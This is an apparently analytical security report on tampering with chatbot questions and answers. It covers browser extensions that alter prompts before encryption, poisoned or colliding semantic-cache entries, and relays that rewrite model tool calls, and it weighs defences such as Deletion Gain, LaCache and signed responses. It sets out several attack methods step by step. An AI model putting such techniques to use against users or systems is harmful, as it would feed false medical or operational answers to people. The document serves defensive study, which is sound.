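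Five runs per model are very few. An attack that worked only half the time would still succeed in all five runs about once in every 32 sets of five, so the true rates could be well below 100%, and the difference between four and five successes is not meaningful. The overall contrast, 14 of 15 against 0 of 15, is too large to be chance, but it comes from a single scenario. The researchers also ran the attack as a simulation on their own machines and reached the models through the companies' programming interfaces. The companies' consumer websites may add safeguards that would change the result.

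All three companies have since released newer models. OpenAI and Anthropic report better resistance, but mostly to attacks in documents and tool results, not in the user's own message.

Experiments by Lee and colleagues support the claim that the models gave almost no protection once something could rewrite the patient's message. This is narrower than their conclusion that it is too early to let patients use these models for medical advice, because how often messages are rewritten depends on the browser.

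### Why an encrypted connection does not help

Chatbot websites use HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between the browser and the server. Someone who controls the hospital's Wi-Fi sees only scrambled data, and the receiving end rejects any data they change. For this reason, *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a study of tampering with AI-written program code, excludes attacks on network traffic.

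But encryption protects a message only between the two ends of the connection, and the browser is one of them. When the patient presses Enter, code in the web page packs her text into a request and passes it to a function built into the browser. The browser then encrypts the request and sends it. A browser extension, a small add-on program such as an ad blocker, can run its own code inside the page. It can edit the text in the input box or replace the sending function with its own version. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists this replacement among the techniques it found in malicious extensions and notes that it operates before encryption. The browser then encrypts the altered question as it would the original.

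An extension can also change the model's answer, because the browser has to decrypt the text before showing it.

The server can't detect any of this from the connection, because the request comes from a logged-in user and has the right format. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), an analysis of weak points in language-model systems, points out that the server can't distinguish the user's words from words added by software on the user's device unless the request carries that information. Even then, the information would prove little here, because the compromised device would supply it.

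### Extensions that copy conversations

Browser extensions that secretly read chatbot conversations are well documented. The security company Koi found that Urban VPN Proxy and seven related extensions, with more than 8 million users between them, copied people's questions and the chatbots' answers on services including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The copying continued even with the VPN off, and the publisher's privacy policy allowed it to disclose the questions for marketing analytics.

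Microsoft investigated extensions that imitated AI assistants and had about 900,000 installs, and found activity in more than 20,000 organisations. Users could decline the data collection at first, but later updates switched it back on. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) describes a supposed ad blocker for ChatGPT that sent copies of the conversation page to a private Discord channel. In June 2026, according to Notebookcheck, researchers found two more ad blockers, with about 90,000 users, recording chats on eight AI platforms. Both did block ads, so their users had little reason to be suspicious.

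*Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes a case close to tampering, in which an extension posed as a tool for Perplexity, an AI search service. It sent each question to the attacker's server, which recorded it and then redirected the browser to the real Perplexity site, where the user got the expected answer. The attacker controlled the redirect address and could probably have put a different question in it, but the paper reports only that the server captured the questions.

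### Extensions that alter conversations

The published examples of altering are demonstrations by researchers. In 2025 the security company LayerX showed in *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* that an extension with no special permissions can read what a user types into ChatGPT or Gemini and insert text of its own. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that researchers at Forever Security took control of AI assistants in five products, including Chrome, Edge and the Claude extension for Chrome. Their extension needed two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use. Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in Edge in July. Nobody had seen criminals use the method.

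Ryu and colleagues also observed 13 participants using a browser altered by an extension. Each wrote two short programs with help from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. The extension sent a copy of each question to a second model, controlled by the researchers, which wrote a version of the code with a security flaw. The screen showed ChatGPT's genuine answer, but when a participant pressed the copy button, the extension put the flawed version on the clipboard. Ten of the 13 submitted both programs with the flaws, although most participants in the study were graduate students with security training.

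This attack left the question and the displayed answer intact and changed the text afterwards. The same substitution could alter a dosing schedule that a clinician copies from a chatbot into a patient's record. Rereading the chatbot's window would not reveal the error, because the answer there would be unchanged.

None of these reports describes an extension in actual use that changed a user's question to a chatbot or the chatbot's answer. Money is probably part of the reason, since copied conversations have many possible buyers, while a false answer benefits only someone with a stake in what a particular reader does next. Criminals do alter pages when doing so earns them money directly. For example, Unit 42 mentions a campaign of six extensions that insert their own referral codes into links to online shops.

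The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it appears. Koi found Urban VPN by scanning for extensions that could read conversations *and* send them elsewhere. Microsoft's advice on detection relies heavily on known extensions and on connections to known attacker servers. An extension that swaps one word for another by a fixed rule doesn't have to send any data, so a search for stolen data could miss it. Urban VPN's code handled every request and reply on the chatbot's page before the browser displayed anything, and an attacker could alter them from the same position.

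### Managed browsers and dedicated applications

A hospital or grid company can manage its staff's browsers centrally and permit only approved extensions. Microsoft recommends that organisations inventory, audit and restrict extensions, and it names permissive company policies as one reason the fake assistants spread so far. Restricting extensions fits the threat well because it removes the attacker's code, so nobody has to recognise a false answer.

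An allowlist's weak point is updates. Urban VPN Proxy had a 4.7-star rating and a "Featured" badge, which Google awards only after a review, so an organisation could easily have approved it. The code that copied AI conversations arrived in an automatic update on 9 July 2025. An organisation would therefore need to approve each version or, more simply, block all extensions on the pages where staff ask consequential questions. Dispatchers can easily work without extensions. Checking permissions is less useful, because LayerX found that an extension can insert prompts without special permissions. Patients at home manage their own browsers, so they get none of this protection. Lee and colleagues consider these patients most at risk because they lack the training to spot bad advice.

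A dedicated client, meaning a separate application used only for the assistant, avoids browser extensions. An attacker would then have to compromise the application or the whole computer, which is usually harder. But a dedicated client doesn't help if the attacker has tampered with the user's account. In another experiment, Ryu and colleagues used ChatGPT's Custom Instructions, a setting whose text the service adds to every question the user asks, whichever browser or application they use. An attacker who has taken over the account can fill in this setting from anywhere, and as of June 2025 ChatGPT did not alert the user to the change. Seven of the eight participants in this experiment submitted code with both flaws. Ryu and colleagues suggest requiring a physical security key to change the setting, emailing the user an alert when it changes, and showing the current instructions in the chat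 window.

Checks on the server run after the question has been altered in the browser, so they cannot recover what the user typed. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that health systems verify the user's identity, screen questions for known attack patterns, control the model's outputs, and require human approval for high-impact actions such as changing a patient's record. The altered question would pass the identity check because the real user is logged in. The screening, like other filters for added instructions, would miss a single swapped word.

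Lee and colleagues also suggest checking answers with several models. But if every model receives the question from the same browser, the same attack may affect all of them, as it did models from three companies in the thalidomide test. A fixed rule that blocks thalidomide for anyone who has said she is pregnant would be more reliable because it doesn't require the original question, though no similarly simple rule covers red ginseng for high blood pressure.

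### Showing the question as the server received it

Another defence is for the server to send back the question it received, *q′*, so that the user can compare it with the one they meant to ask, *q*. The server can't make this comparison itself because it never had *q*. In the browser attack that Lee and colleagues simulated, the returned text would show the hidden instructions in full above the patient's own words. It would also expose tampering with Custom Instructions if it included everything the service had added. An ordinary chat window may not reveal either change, since the page can show what the user typed without retrieving what the server received.

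A compromised browser can falsify this display. The server's copy of *q′* arrives in the same page as everything else, so the extension can edit it before the user sees it. If the extension replaced "real-time load" with "historical load" in the outgoing question, it can restore "real-time load" in the returned copy, and the user sees a perfect match. Attackers already have a reason to build this step because, as Ryu and colleagues note, an altered question must not show up later in the chat window. A digital signature from the server would not solve the problem either, because the extension could also rewrite the message telling the user whether the check had passed.

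The comparison works if the received question reaches the user by a route outside the browser, such as a phone app. Many banks similarly show the payee and amount on a customer's phone before a transfer goes through. The attacker would then have to compromise both devices. Few people will read every question twice, so it makes sense to reserve the check for questions that lead to a prescription or a switching order. The check also protects only the question. An extension that leaves the question alone and edits the answer would go undetected. The phone would therefore have to show the answer as well, and the user would do better to read it there instead of in the browser.

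## A stored answer returned for the wrong question

To alter questions in a browser, an attacker must first get malicious code onto the operator's computer. A semantic cache, which reuses stored answers for similar questions, creates an easier route. If several people share the cache, an attacker with an ordinary user account can mislead all of them without touching their devices. The operator's question arrives intact and the screen shows exactly what the model wrote, but the model wrote it for someone else's question, so only the binding requirement of the four fails.

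Companies use semantic caches because running a language model costs money and takes time, and people often ask similar questions. AWS, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Cloud all offer them.

### How a cache matches questions

Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, describe the steps in GPTCache, the first and largest open-source semantic cache:

1. An embedding model converts the new question into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning.
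2. The cache compares this embedding with those of the stored questions and picks the closest few.
3. A second, slower model scores how similar each of these is to the new question.
4. If the best score reaches a threshold, 0.8 by default, the cache returns the answer stored with that question, and the language model never runs. Otherwise the model answers, and the cache stores the new question and its answer.

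The three cloud services work in much the same way but use a single embedding model throughout.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *u* and *v*,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

where *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*u*| is the length of *u*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

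As an example with invented numbers and only three entries per embedding, suppose the cache holds the question "How heavily is line A loaded?" with the embedding (4, 2, 1). A dispatcher then asks "How heavily is line B loaded?", which has the embedding (4, 1, 2). The products of matching entries sum to 16 + 2 + 2 = 20 and each embedding has length √21, so the similarity is 20/21, or about 0.95. This is above a threshold of 0.8, so the dispatcher receives the loading of line A.

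A stricter threshold may not help. Suppose "How close is line A to its limit?" has the embedding (3, 3, 0). Its similarity to the stored question is 18/(√21 × √18), about 0.93. The stored answer suits this question, but any threshold low enough to accept this question also accepts the one about line B.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, call a match valid if the stored answer is correct and complete for the new question. They replayed public collections of prompts, with no attacker, through a cache with a similarity threshold of 0.90. Only 15.8% of the matches among 63,796 chatbot prompts and 14.2% of those among 60,000 search queries were valid according to the collections' labels. The true error rate may be lower, since an answer can be good enough for a question with a different label.

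A threshold of 0.90 is also lenient for the embedding model in the replay. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for five embedding models so that each would accept the same 500 pairs of reworded questions. The thresholds ranged from 0.556 to 0.904, and the threshold for a version of the replay's model was 0.888. The same threshold is therefore stricter for some models than for others, and a company that changes its embedding model has to set the threshold again.

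Control-room questions would probably be difficult for a semantic cache. Many follow a few patterns and differ only in the name of a line, a substation or a day, so the word that determines the answer is a small part of the text.

### A planted answer

Wu and colleagues presented their attack at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send questions and read the replies. The attacker picks a question that other people are likely to ask, such as whether a child can take aspirin, and sends a version with extra text that leads the model to a particular false answer. The cache stores the attacker's question and the false answer. When a parent later asks about aspirin, the attacker's question is the closest match, and the parent gets the false answer.

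Better training of the model wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the attacker writes the whole prompt and can request the text they want the victim to see. In one example from the study, a garbled question asks for an introduction to Mount Fuji. Providing one is correct behavior for the model, but the cache can then return that answer to somebody who asks what the highest mountain in the world is.

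In each test, the cache already held 1,000 questions from three public collections, and the researchers made 500 attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the victim's answer had the meaning the attacker wanted, a stricter condition than in χmera. The attack success rate was 88% on GPTCache with text, 82% on AWS, 89% on Azure and 87% on Alibaba, although the detailed AWS results average 81%. The GPTCache figure combines attacks made with and without knowledge of the cache's embedding model, while all the attacks on the cloud services were made without it.

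A victim can receive the planted answer even after wording the question differently from the attacker. Wu and colleagues generated 20 rewordings of each of 20 target questions on GPTCache, and 95.7% of the rewordings returned the planted answer when the attacker had no knowledge of the embedding model. The researchers ran the cloud tests in their own installations and affected no customers. Alibaba confirmed the risk and promised a warning in its documentation, while AWS and Azure said they were investigating.

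The success rate depends heavily on the setup. Zhang, Yao and colleagues reproduced the attack with a different embedding model and got 80%. In Liang and colleagues' version, only 3% to 8% of attempts would have misled a victim, depending on how the attacker phrased the extra text. That rose to 22% to 69% when the attacker also tuned the text against the embedding model. Liang and colleagues' rates were probably lower because they often planted whole sentences, while the other two teams planted short wrong answers such as a name, and more added text moves a question's embedding further from its target.

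A planted answer does not last long under the default settings. Alibaba's cache deletes each entry after 10 seconds, and Wu and colleagues applied the same expiry time to AWS and Azure, which set no default. GPTCache keeps 1,000 entries and discards the oldest first. With 500 simulated users together sending about two questions a second, every entry would be replaced in roughly nine minutes if every question were new.

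But the attacker can plant the answer again. Wu and colleagues estimate that keeping a planted answer in the cache of Alibaba's service for a day would take about 8,600 requests and cost around 90 US cents. In a control room with a few dozen named accounts, 8,600 copies of one question would be easy to notice. However, such a small staff would get almost no use from a 10-second cache, and if the company extended the expiry time to an hour, the attacker would need only 24 requests a day.

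A shared cache also supplies the missing step in Ruan and colleagues' argument that many connected terminals make an attack more likely. An attacker with access to one terminal can then change what people at other desks read, so the number of people who can add entries becomes a reasonable measure of the risk.

### A match between unrelated questions

The attacker in the NDSS study usually keeps the victim's question inside the planted one, so the two are similar in meaning. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, first posted in January 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed that the two texts can be about unrelated subjects. Their attacker starts with an unrelated malicious instruction and uses a program to search for words to append, often meaningless ones, until the embedding is close to that of the victim's question. They call this a key collision, because the embedding is the key under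 which the cache stores an answer.

The name comes from hash functions, which turn data of any size into a short code. In a hash function built for security, changing one character of the input changes the code completely, so it is very hard to find a second input with a chosen code. An embedding model, by contrast, must give similar questions similar embeddings, or the cache could not match reworded questions. An attacker can therefore move toward a target in small steps and check after each one whether it helped.

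Zhang, Liu and colleagues also derive a lower limit on wrong matches. Let *h* be the probability that the cache returns a particular stored answer to an incoming question, and let *v* be the probability that this answer suits an incoming question. Then the share of wrong answers among the matches is at least

1 − *v*/*h*.

If the answer suits 2% of incoming questions and the cache returns it for 5%, at least 60% of those replies are wrong. This minimum holds with or without an attacker, and it shows only that a cache that matches too broadly must make mistakes. The evidence that an attacker can cause a collision with any question they choose is experimental.

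The targets were a sample of 50 ordinary questions. On GPTCache, the planted entry matched the target 86.9% of the time when the attacker tested candidates on the cache itself, and 83.1% when the attacker first used a local substitute. The corresponding rates were 80.6% and 78.2% on AWS, and 88.3% and 86.7% on Azure. An attacker can recognise a match because a stored answer arrives faster than a new one. Keeping the embedding model secret gives some protection, because text tuned for one model matched at least 92% of the time on that model but about 50% of the time on a dissimilar one.

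People are less likely to believe an answer returned through a key collision than a planted answer on the right topic. In a case that Zhang, Yao and colleagues reproduce, someone asks when the bridge at the Hoover Dam was built, and the answer that comes back is the text of an email requesting a salary report. Software that acts on answers no person has read is more exposed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a financial agent whose cache matched a harmless question about market news with a planted entry, and the agent placed an order to sell 5,000 shares.

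Key collisions are also easier to stop. In tests by Liang and colleagues, nearly all colliding questions that passed a threshold of 0.80 scored below 0.90. Zhang, Yao and colleagues blocked 95.5% of collisions by raising the threshold until the cache rejected 5% of legitimate matches. The same change blocked only 37.2% of entries planted by the NDSS method. But an attacker who expected a higher threshold could search longer for collisions that pass it, so the change may block fewer collisions in future.

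### Checking a match before using it

Filters that inspect only the incoming question perform badly. Wu and colleagues tested three: one flags improbable text, one rewrites each question in other words, and one takes a vote among three published detectors of prompt injection. They scored them by F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged questions that are malicious, with recall *R*, the share of malicious questions that the filter flags:

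F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

The three filters averaged 0.37, 0.53 and 0.50, where a perfect filter scores 1. The first caught nearly every planted question, but only about one in five of the questions it flagged was malicious. The vote caught at least 95% of planted questions that used typical injection wording, but at most a third of those in which the attacker supplied false background information instead.

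Wu and colleagues' own detector measures how improbable the stored answer is as a reply to the new question. For example, a description of Mount Fuji is an unlikely reply to a question about the world's highest mountain. The detector's F1 was 0.87 on 100 questions. The researchers acknowledge that it is weaker on open-ended questions because, for example, an advertisement for an obscure headset is a natural reply to "What is the best VR device today?"

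The detector did worse in later tests by Zhang, Yao and colleagues. At a setting that rejected 5% of legitimate matches, it blocked 41% to 55% of planted entries, depending on the attack. It blocked only 1.5% of those made with one of the NDSS study's own three methods.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues look for the attacker's added text instead. A planted question consists of some version of the victim's question plus something that produces the false answer. Removing the addition should make the rest *more* similar to the victim's question, whereas removing part of an honest rewording usually makes it less similar. For a stored question *k* and a new question *q*, they try many shortened versions *s* of *k* and compute what they call Deletion Gain:

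DG(*k*, *q*) = max over *s* of cos(*s*, *q*) − cos(*k*, *q*).

In one example, the new question asks for Samuel Blackwell's date of death, and the planted one asks when he died but has the year 1945 attached. Removing the year raises the similarity from 0.974 to 0.996, a gain of 0.022, which is well above the alarm level of about 0.003. Removing a harmless phrase such as "Please tell me" also raises the similarity, so a second check tests whether the removed text influenced the stored answer. Here the stored answer contains "1945" and the new question doesn't, so the cache rejects the match and the model generates a new answer.

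At a 5% rate of false alarms, the two checks together blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of planted entries, depending on the attack. With three other embedding models, they blocked 71% to 80% of entries planted by the hardest attack. The cache does most of the computation for the checks when it stores an entry, so a match takes only 0.02 to 0.11 milliseconds longer. A false alarm causes one extra run of the model, so a company can tolerate many more of them than if each one interrupted an operator.

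When the cache finds a match, LaCache has a model write the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer to the new question, then compares their embedding with that of the stored answer's first 20 tokens. Liang and colleagues reason that an attacker fully controls the planted question but has much less control over the model's answer to it. A harmful answer usually has to differ clearly from the genuine one, and the difference tends to show in its opening words. In their main tests, planted entries that matched 80% to 97% of the time without a defence got through at most 14% of the time with LaCache. The cache still served stored answers to 93% of legitimate rewordings. Each check took 69 to 109 milliseconds, and the researchers estimate that LaCache keeps 73% to 97% of an ordinary cache's computing savings.

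Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared the main options on the same planted entries, with each check set to reject about 5% of legitimate matches. The table gives the attack success rate. They devised the first attack themselves, in which the attacker works a short false answer into a question of normal length. The times for LaCache and the NDSS detector come from Liang and colleagues, who used different hardware.

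| Check | Short false answer worked into the question | NDSS attack | Key collision | Added time per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 80% | 92% | none |
| Higher threshold | 22% | 49% | 4% | none |
| NDSS detector | 5% | 28% | 46% | 10 ms |
| LaCache | 6% | 45% | 0% | 69–109 ms |
| Second language model as judge | 6% | 24% | 0% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion Gain with answer check | 0.6% | 3% | 1% | 0.02–0.11 ms |

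The winning method's inventors ran this comparison, so some caution is in order. But LaCache's poor result against the NDSS attack has a plausible cause. Its mathematical guarantee covers only false answers that differ clearly in meaning from the true one, and a single wrong name or number changes an embedding very little. In Liang and colleagues' own examples, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" scored 0.824 against the genuine answer, and a claim that water boils at 80 °C at sea level scored 0.827. Both would pass LaCache's threshold of 0.70. More than a tenth of legitimate matches score below 0.74, so a threshold high enough to stop these two errors would also lose much of the cache's benefit.

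Wrong numbers are the main worry in a control room. An assistant that answers from live data has to look up the data before it can write even the first 20 tokens, so LaCache would save less there. Once the assistant has the current figure, it might as well use that instead of a stored answer.

Deletion Gain has a different limitation, which is that it detects added text rather than wrong matches in general. In the replay without an attacker, it rejected 30.6% of all matches among the chatbot prompts and 3.5% among the search queries. After accounting for valid matches, it stopped about 35% of the wrong matches among the chatbot prompts and about 3% among the search queries.

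### An old answer to the same question

Binding can also fail without an attacker. For example, a dispatcher may ask for the present load and the cache may return that morning's answer to the same question. The answer was true when the model wrote it, but like a planted answer, it belongs to a different request. The dispatcher could not tell from the screen whether the load figure was out of date or an attacker had swapped it.

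The checks on a match help little here because the two questions are identical. Their similarity is exactly 1, so no threshold can separate them. Deletion Gain has no added text to detect, and LaCache would compare two sentences that differ only in a number. An attacker could exploit this by asking an ordinary question about load when demand is low, which leaves an answer that was true at the time in the cache for someone to receive later.

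Age has to be part of the decision. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes FreshCache, which estimates the probability that a stored result is out of date and reuses an answer only if that probability is below 10%. Its estimate starts from exponential decay. In the simplest version, if the true answer changes on average once every *T*, the probability that it has changed after time *t* is

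1 − e^(−*t*/*T*),

which reaches 10% at about *t* = 0.105*T*. The cache could reuse an answer from a manual that changes every two years for about eleven weeks. If the load reading changes every four seconds, it could reuse the figure for less than half a second.

On a benchmark of web questions, FreshCache avoided 98% of searches, and 3.3% of its results were stale. Another method, SemanticTTL, avoided 72% of searches, and 14.9% of its results were stale. A 3.3% rate may be acceptable for web search, but it is poor for a dispatcher who cannot tell which results are stale. A stored answer should therefore at least show when the model wrote it.

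### Separate caches, or none

A company can avoid much of this by restricting who shares a cache. If each user has a separate one, nobody can receive an answer that another user planted. Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that one person seldom asks the same thing twice, so separate caches find fewer matches and store more duplicates. A cache for each group is a compromise. Dispatchers might share one that contractors and office staff cannot add to, and an attacker would then need a dispatcher's account. Separate caches don't prevent stale answers or confusion between line A and line B, since those errors don't require a second user.

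Excluding time-dependent questions from the cache prevents most stale answers, if the system can recognise those questions. Looking for words such as "now" is unreliable, because "What is the load?" contains none. A safer rule is to store no answer for which the assistant fetched live measurements, which the software can identify from its record of data requests. The system could instead store the database query and run it again each time. Companies already cache such queries, according to Wu and colleagues. Rerunning the query would keep the figures current, but a query about the wrong line would still return the wrong line's data, and a planted query could expose or change records.

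For a small group of operators, the simplest choice is to have no semantic cache. In measurements by Liang and colleagues, a mid-sized model handling one request at a time used 2.7 seconds of GPU time to produce a 256-token answer without a cache. With a cache that answered half of all questions, the average was 1.3 seconds. By this rough estimate, a control room that asked 1,000 questions a day would save about 22 minutes of GPU time a day by running the cache, or a few hours if its model needed ten times as much GPU time. The company could still use prompt caching, which reuses intermediate calculations when two requests begin with identical text, because the model then writes a new answer every time.

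## Relays that rewrite the model's answer

A relay is a service that forwards messages between an application and a model provider. Someone who controls one sees each question as it arrives and can change the answer on its way back, whereas someone who plants an answer in a cache has to guess what other people will ask. Even if the question reaches the model intact and the model answers it correctly, a relay can violate the requirement that the displayed answer mean the same as the one the model produced.

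### Plain text between two encrypted connections

Each model provider has its own programming interface, account and bill. A relay (also called a router, proxy or gateway) lets users reach all their providers through one address and one access key, and it can switch to another provider when one fails. Some people also use relays to pay less, or to reach a provider from regions where it restricts access. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, in *Rewriting the Response Path*. Letting users choose where messages go made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those accepted the user's own key or a custom address.

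To use a relay, the user enters its web address in place of the provider's. The application then opens an HTTPS connection to the relay. The relay decrypts the message, reads which model it is for, adds an API key for that model's provider, and sends the message to the provider over a second encrypted connection. The answer returns the same way. The relay therefore holds both the question and the answer in plain text. It does not need to break any encryption, because it is an intended endpoint of both connections.

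The certificate on the first connection proves that the application has reached the relay that the application's owner chose, and the certificate on the second proves that the relay has reached the provider. Neither shows the application whether the relay passed the text on unchanged. Here the relay changes the text after decrypting it and before encrypting it again, whereas the browser attacks changed it before it was encrypted.

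Relays can also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller, which uses an aggregator, which uses OpenRouter. The developer chose only the reseller and can't see the other relays, yet every relay in the chain can rewrite the answer.

### What 428 relays did

The main evidence of misconduct comes from *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026). The researchers bought access to 28 paid relays on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and in Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent, a program that lets a model write code and run commands, through each relay. The agent executed every command that came back on an isolated test machine, while the researchers watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. They also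 passed monitored credentials through the relays to detect whether anyone used them.

Nine relays, one paid and eight free, injected malicious code into responses. Seventeen free relays used a planted credential for Amazon's cloud, and one relay emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

Two of the nine relays hid their rewriting. One returned the model's answers unchanged for the first 50 requests. The other rewrote answers only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval, on projects written in Rust or Go. A short test would have missed both, so the count of nine is a minimum.

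The count also leaves out changes to the wording of an answer, the tampering that matters most for question answering. According to Crosley, the researchers counted a relay only if it changed a tool call, which is a structured instruction to run a program, into a command or software package that the attacker controlled. A relay that changed "62%" to "26%" in a sentence would have counted as clean, and nobody knows how many relays do that.

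The sample also can't be used to estimate a rate for the gateways that large companies use. The relays came from the cheap end of the market, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates account for most of the free ones. Liu and colleagues excluded enterprise and invitation-only services, and they didn't test OpenRouter. A grid company that buys a gateway under contract can also sue the supplier. Even for paid relays of the kind they bought, one in 28 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%.

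Even when an operator has a contract with an honest supplier, traffic can end up somewhere neither party intended. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected relays as decoys, and other people's messages began passing through them. The decoys carried 440 coding sessions, and in 401 of them the agent was running commands without approval. The users could not see that their messages passed through a stranger's machine.

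A company can run its own relay instead, but then it depends on the relay's software. The most widely used open-source relay is LiteLLM. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li et al., 2026) counts more than 240 million downloads of its packaged version. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. These versions stole credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

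Accounts differ on how the attackers got in. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the compromise to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package in place of the intended one. Crosley traces it to a stolen publishing token, which let the attackers release the malicious versions as if they were the maintainers. None of these accounts reports that those versions altered answers, but the code ran inside the relay, where it could have. It also reached companies that had never bought access from a marketplace.

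Ordinary flaws in relay software matter too. Crosley reviews eleven LiteLLM security advisories that a public vulnerability database added in October 2026. One flaw, which the maintainers fixed in August, let any authenticated user make the relay send its provider keys to a server they chose.

### A changed field in a working program

Luo and colleagues tested what a hostile relay could achieve. They write a model's response as

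*r* = (*x*, *c*)

where *x* is the text a person reads and *c* is the set of fields that make software act, such as the name of a program to run and the values to give it. Their relay waits until the model has finished, changes one field in *c*, and has the same model reword the surrounding text to fit. This rewording removes much of the clash in style that Fastowski and colleagues expected of edited replies, although it roughly doubles the number of tokens used in that turn, which could show up in the user's accounts.

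In the first experiment, coding agents fixed real bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. The bugs came from the SWE-bench benchmark, and each had public tests that check whether the program works. The researchers added a hidden test for a security weakness, and the relay tried to insert that weakness into the fix. This was feasible for 12 of 18 bugs, which gave 60 runs across five models. The hidden security test failed in 69.0% of runs with the attack and 10.5% without it.

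According to the paper's table, the public tests passed in only 51.7% of the same runs, so they can't have passed in all of the 69.0%, as the introduction says they did. The two outcomes coincided in at most 51.7% of runs and at least 20.7%, the amount by which the two rates together exceed 100%. Many of the public-test failures have nothing to do with the relay, because the agents passed those tests in only 58.1% of runs even without an attack.

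The second experiment used APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with 100 problems for each of the five models. Under attack, the solutions to 62.4% of the problems passed the public tests, and 99.7% of those solutions contained the relay's change. None of the solutions produced without an attack had the weakness.

Inspecting the content afterwards did not reliably reveal the change. Fu and colleagues found the same weakness in four widely used coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. None of the four resisted a relay's changes without extra safeguards.

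Better model training can't help, because the relay acts after the model has finished. On a benchmark of agent tasks in ten professional roles, Luo and colleagues redirected the agent in 89.1% of cases by changing a field, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection. They warn against reading this as a contest between the two attacks, because prompt injection has to get past the model's training and the relay doesn't.

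### How sign-c authenticates a response

To detect the change, the application needs something from the provider's side that a relay can't forge, such as a digital signature. The signer uses a secret key to compute a short code from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code belongs to exactly that message.

Luo and colleagues built a system of this kind called sign-c. It consists of two programs, a gateway in front of the model and a *shim* on the user's computer, with the relay between them. An exchange goes as follows:

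1. The shim signs the outgoing request with its own key, and the gateway checks that signature before passing the request to the model.
2. When the model has replied, the gateway puts the action fields into a canonical form, a standard way of writing them that ignores differences in layout.
3. The gateway signs a short record that links this reply to this request.
4. The relay forwards the reply and the signature.
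5. The shim computes the same record from the request it sent and the reply it received. If the two records match and the signature is valid, the agent may act. Otherwise the shim blocks the action and reports whether the reply changed, the request changed, or the relay replayed an old message.

The signed record is

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*m*)), H(κ(*c*))⟩

where *s* identifies the session, *t* is the number of the turn, *m* is the request, κ is the conversion to canonical form, and H is a secure hash function. The first three items provide the binding that a semantic cache lacks. If a relay returned a correct, signed reply from another session, the session and turn would not match and the shim would reject it. A cache on the model's side of the gateway would escape this check, since the gateway would sign the stored answer as if it were new.

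The canonical form is needed because honest relays change the layout of messages. One relay might receive `{"line":"A","limit":800}` and send on `{ "limit": 800, "line": "A" }`. A program reads both the same way, but a signature over the exact characters would fail. The two messages have the same canonical form, but changing 800 to 900 would alter it. The form keeps the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments. It also keeps the reason the model stopped writing.

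The simplest way for a relay to get around the signature would be to delete it, so that the shim might treat the provider as one that doesn't sign. Pinning prevents this. The shim stores the route's key in advance, along with the rule that every response on that route must be signed, so it treats a missing signature as an attack. It must get both the key and the rule without going through the relay, which could substitute its own key. They can come with the installed program, or the shim can fetch them directly from the provider's website. The relay can still refuse to forward messages on a pinned route, but the user would notice.

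Luo and colleagues ran sign-c on new-api, a popular open-source relay, where it rejected every response in which they had tampered with an action field. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to a median model response time of 17.8 seconds, an overhead of 0.0167%. For a short question that the model answers in one second, the overhead would be about 0.3%, still too small to notice.

Sign-c rejected none of 694 untampered responses in one test, and none of the clean originals in the coding tests. These messages differed only in field order and spacing. The tests did not cover relays that reassemble a reply delivered in pieces or convert between two providers' formats, and either could cause false alarms. Even for the traffic the tests covered, zero rejections in 694 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, or four false rejections a day in a control room that asks 1,000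 questions a day.

In these tests, the researchers' own gateway signed each response, so the signature proved that the response had passed through that gateway. It would prove that the response came from the provider only if the provider ran the gateway and held the key.

### The sentence an operator reads

Sign-c signs *c* but not *x*, so it does not authenticate free-form prose, which Luo and colleagues list as a limitation. That makes sense for a coding agent, where the damage comes from the commands it runs. But a dispatcher who asks how heavily line A is loaded gets the answer in *x*. If the model writes "Line A is at 96% of its rating" and the relay changes this to "69%", no tool call changes, the record matches, and the shim accepts the reply. The claim "rejects every tampered response" therefore doesn't apply to question answering, because the experiments tampered only with fields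 that trigger actions.

It is also unclear whether the signature would catch a relay that changed the request, for example by replacing "tomorrow" with "today". The published canonical form lists tool calls and the reason for stopping, but a typed question contains neither, and the paper doesn't say what the form includes for a request. The same doubt applies to measurements. An assistant that looks up the load has to send the figure to the model, and if the model runs at an outside provider, the figure passes through the relay too.

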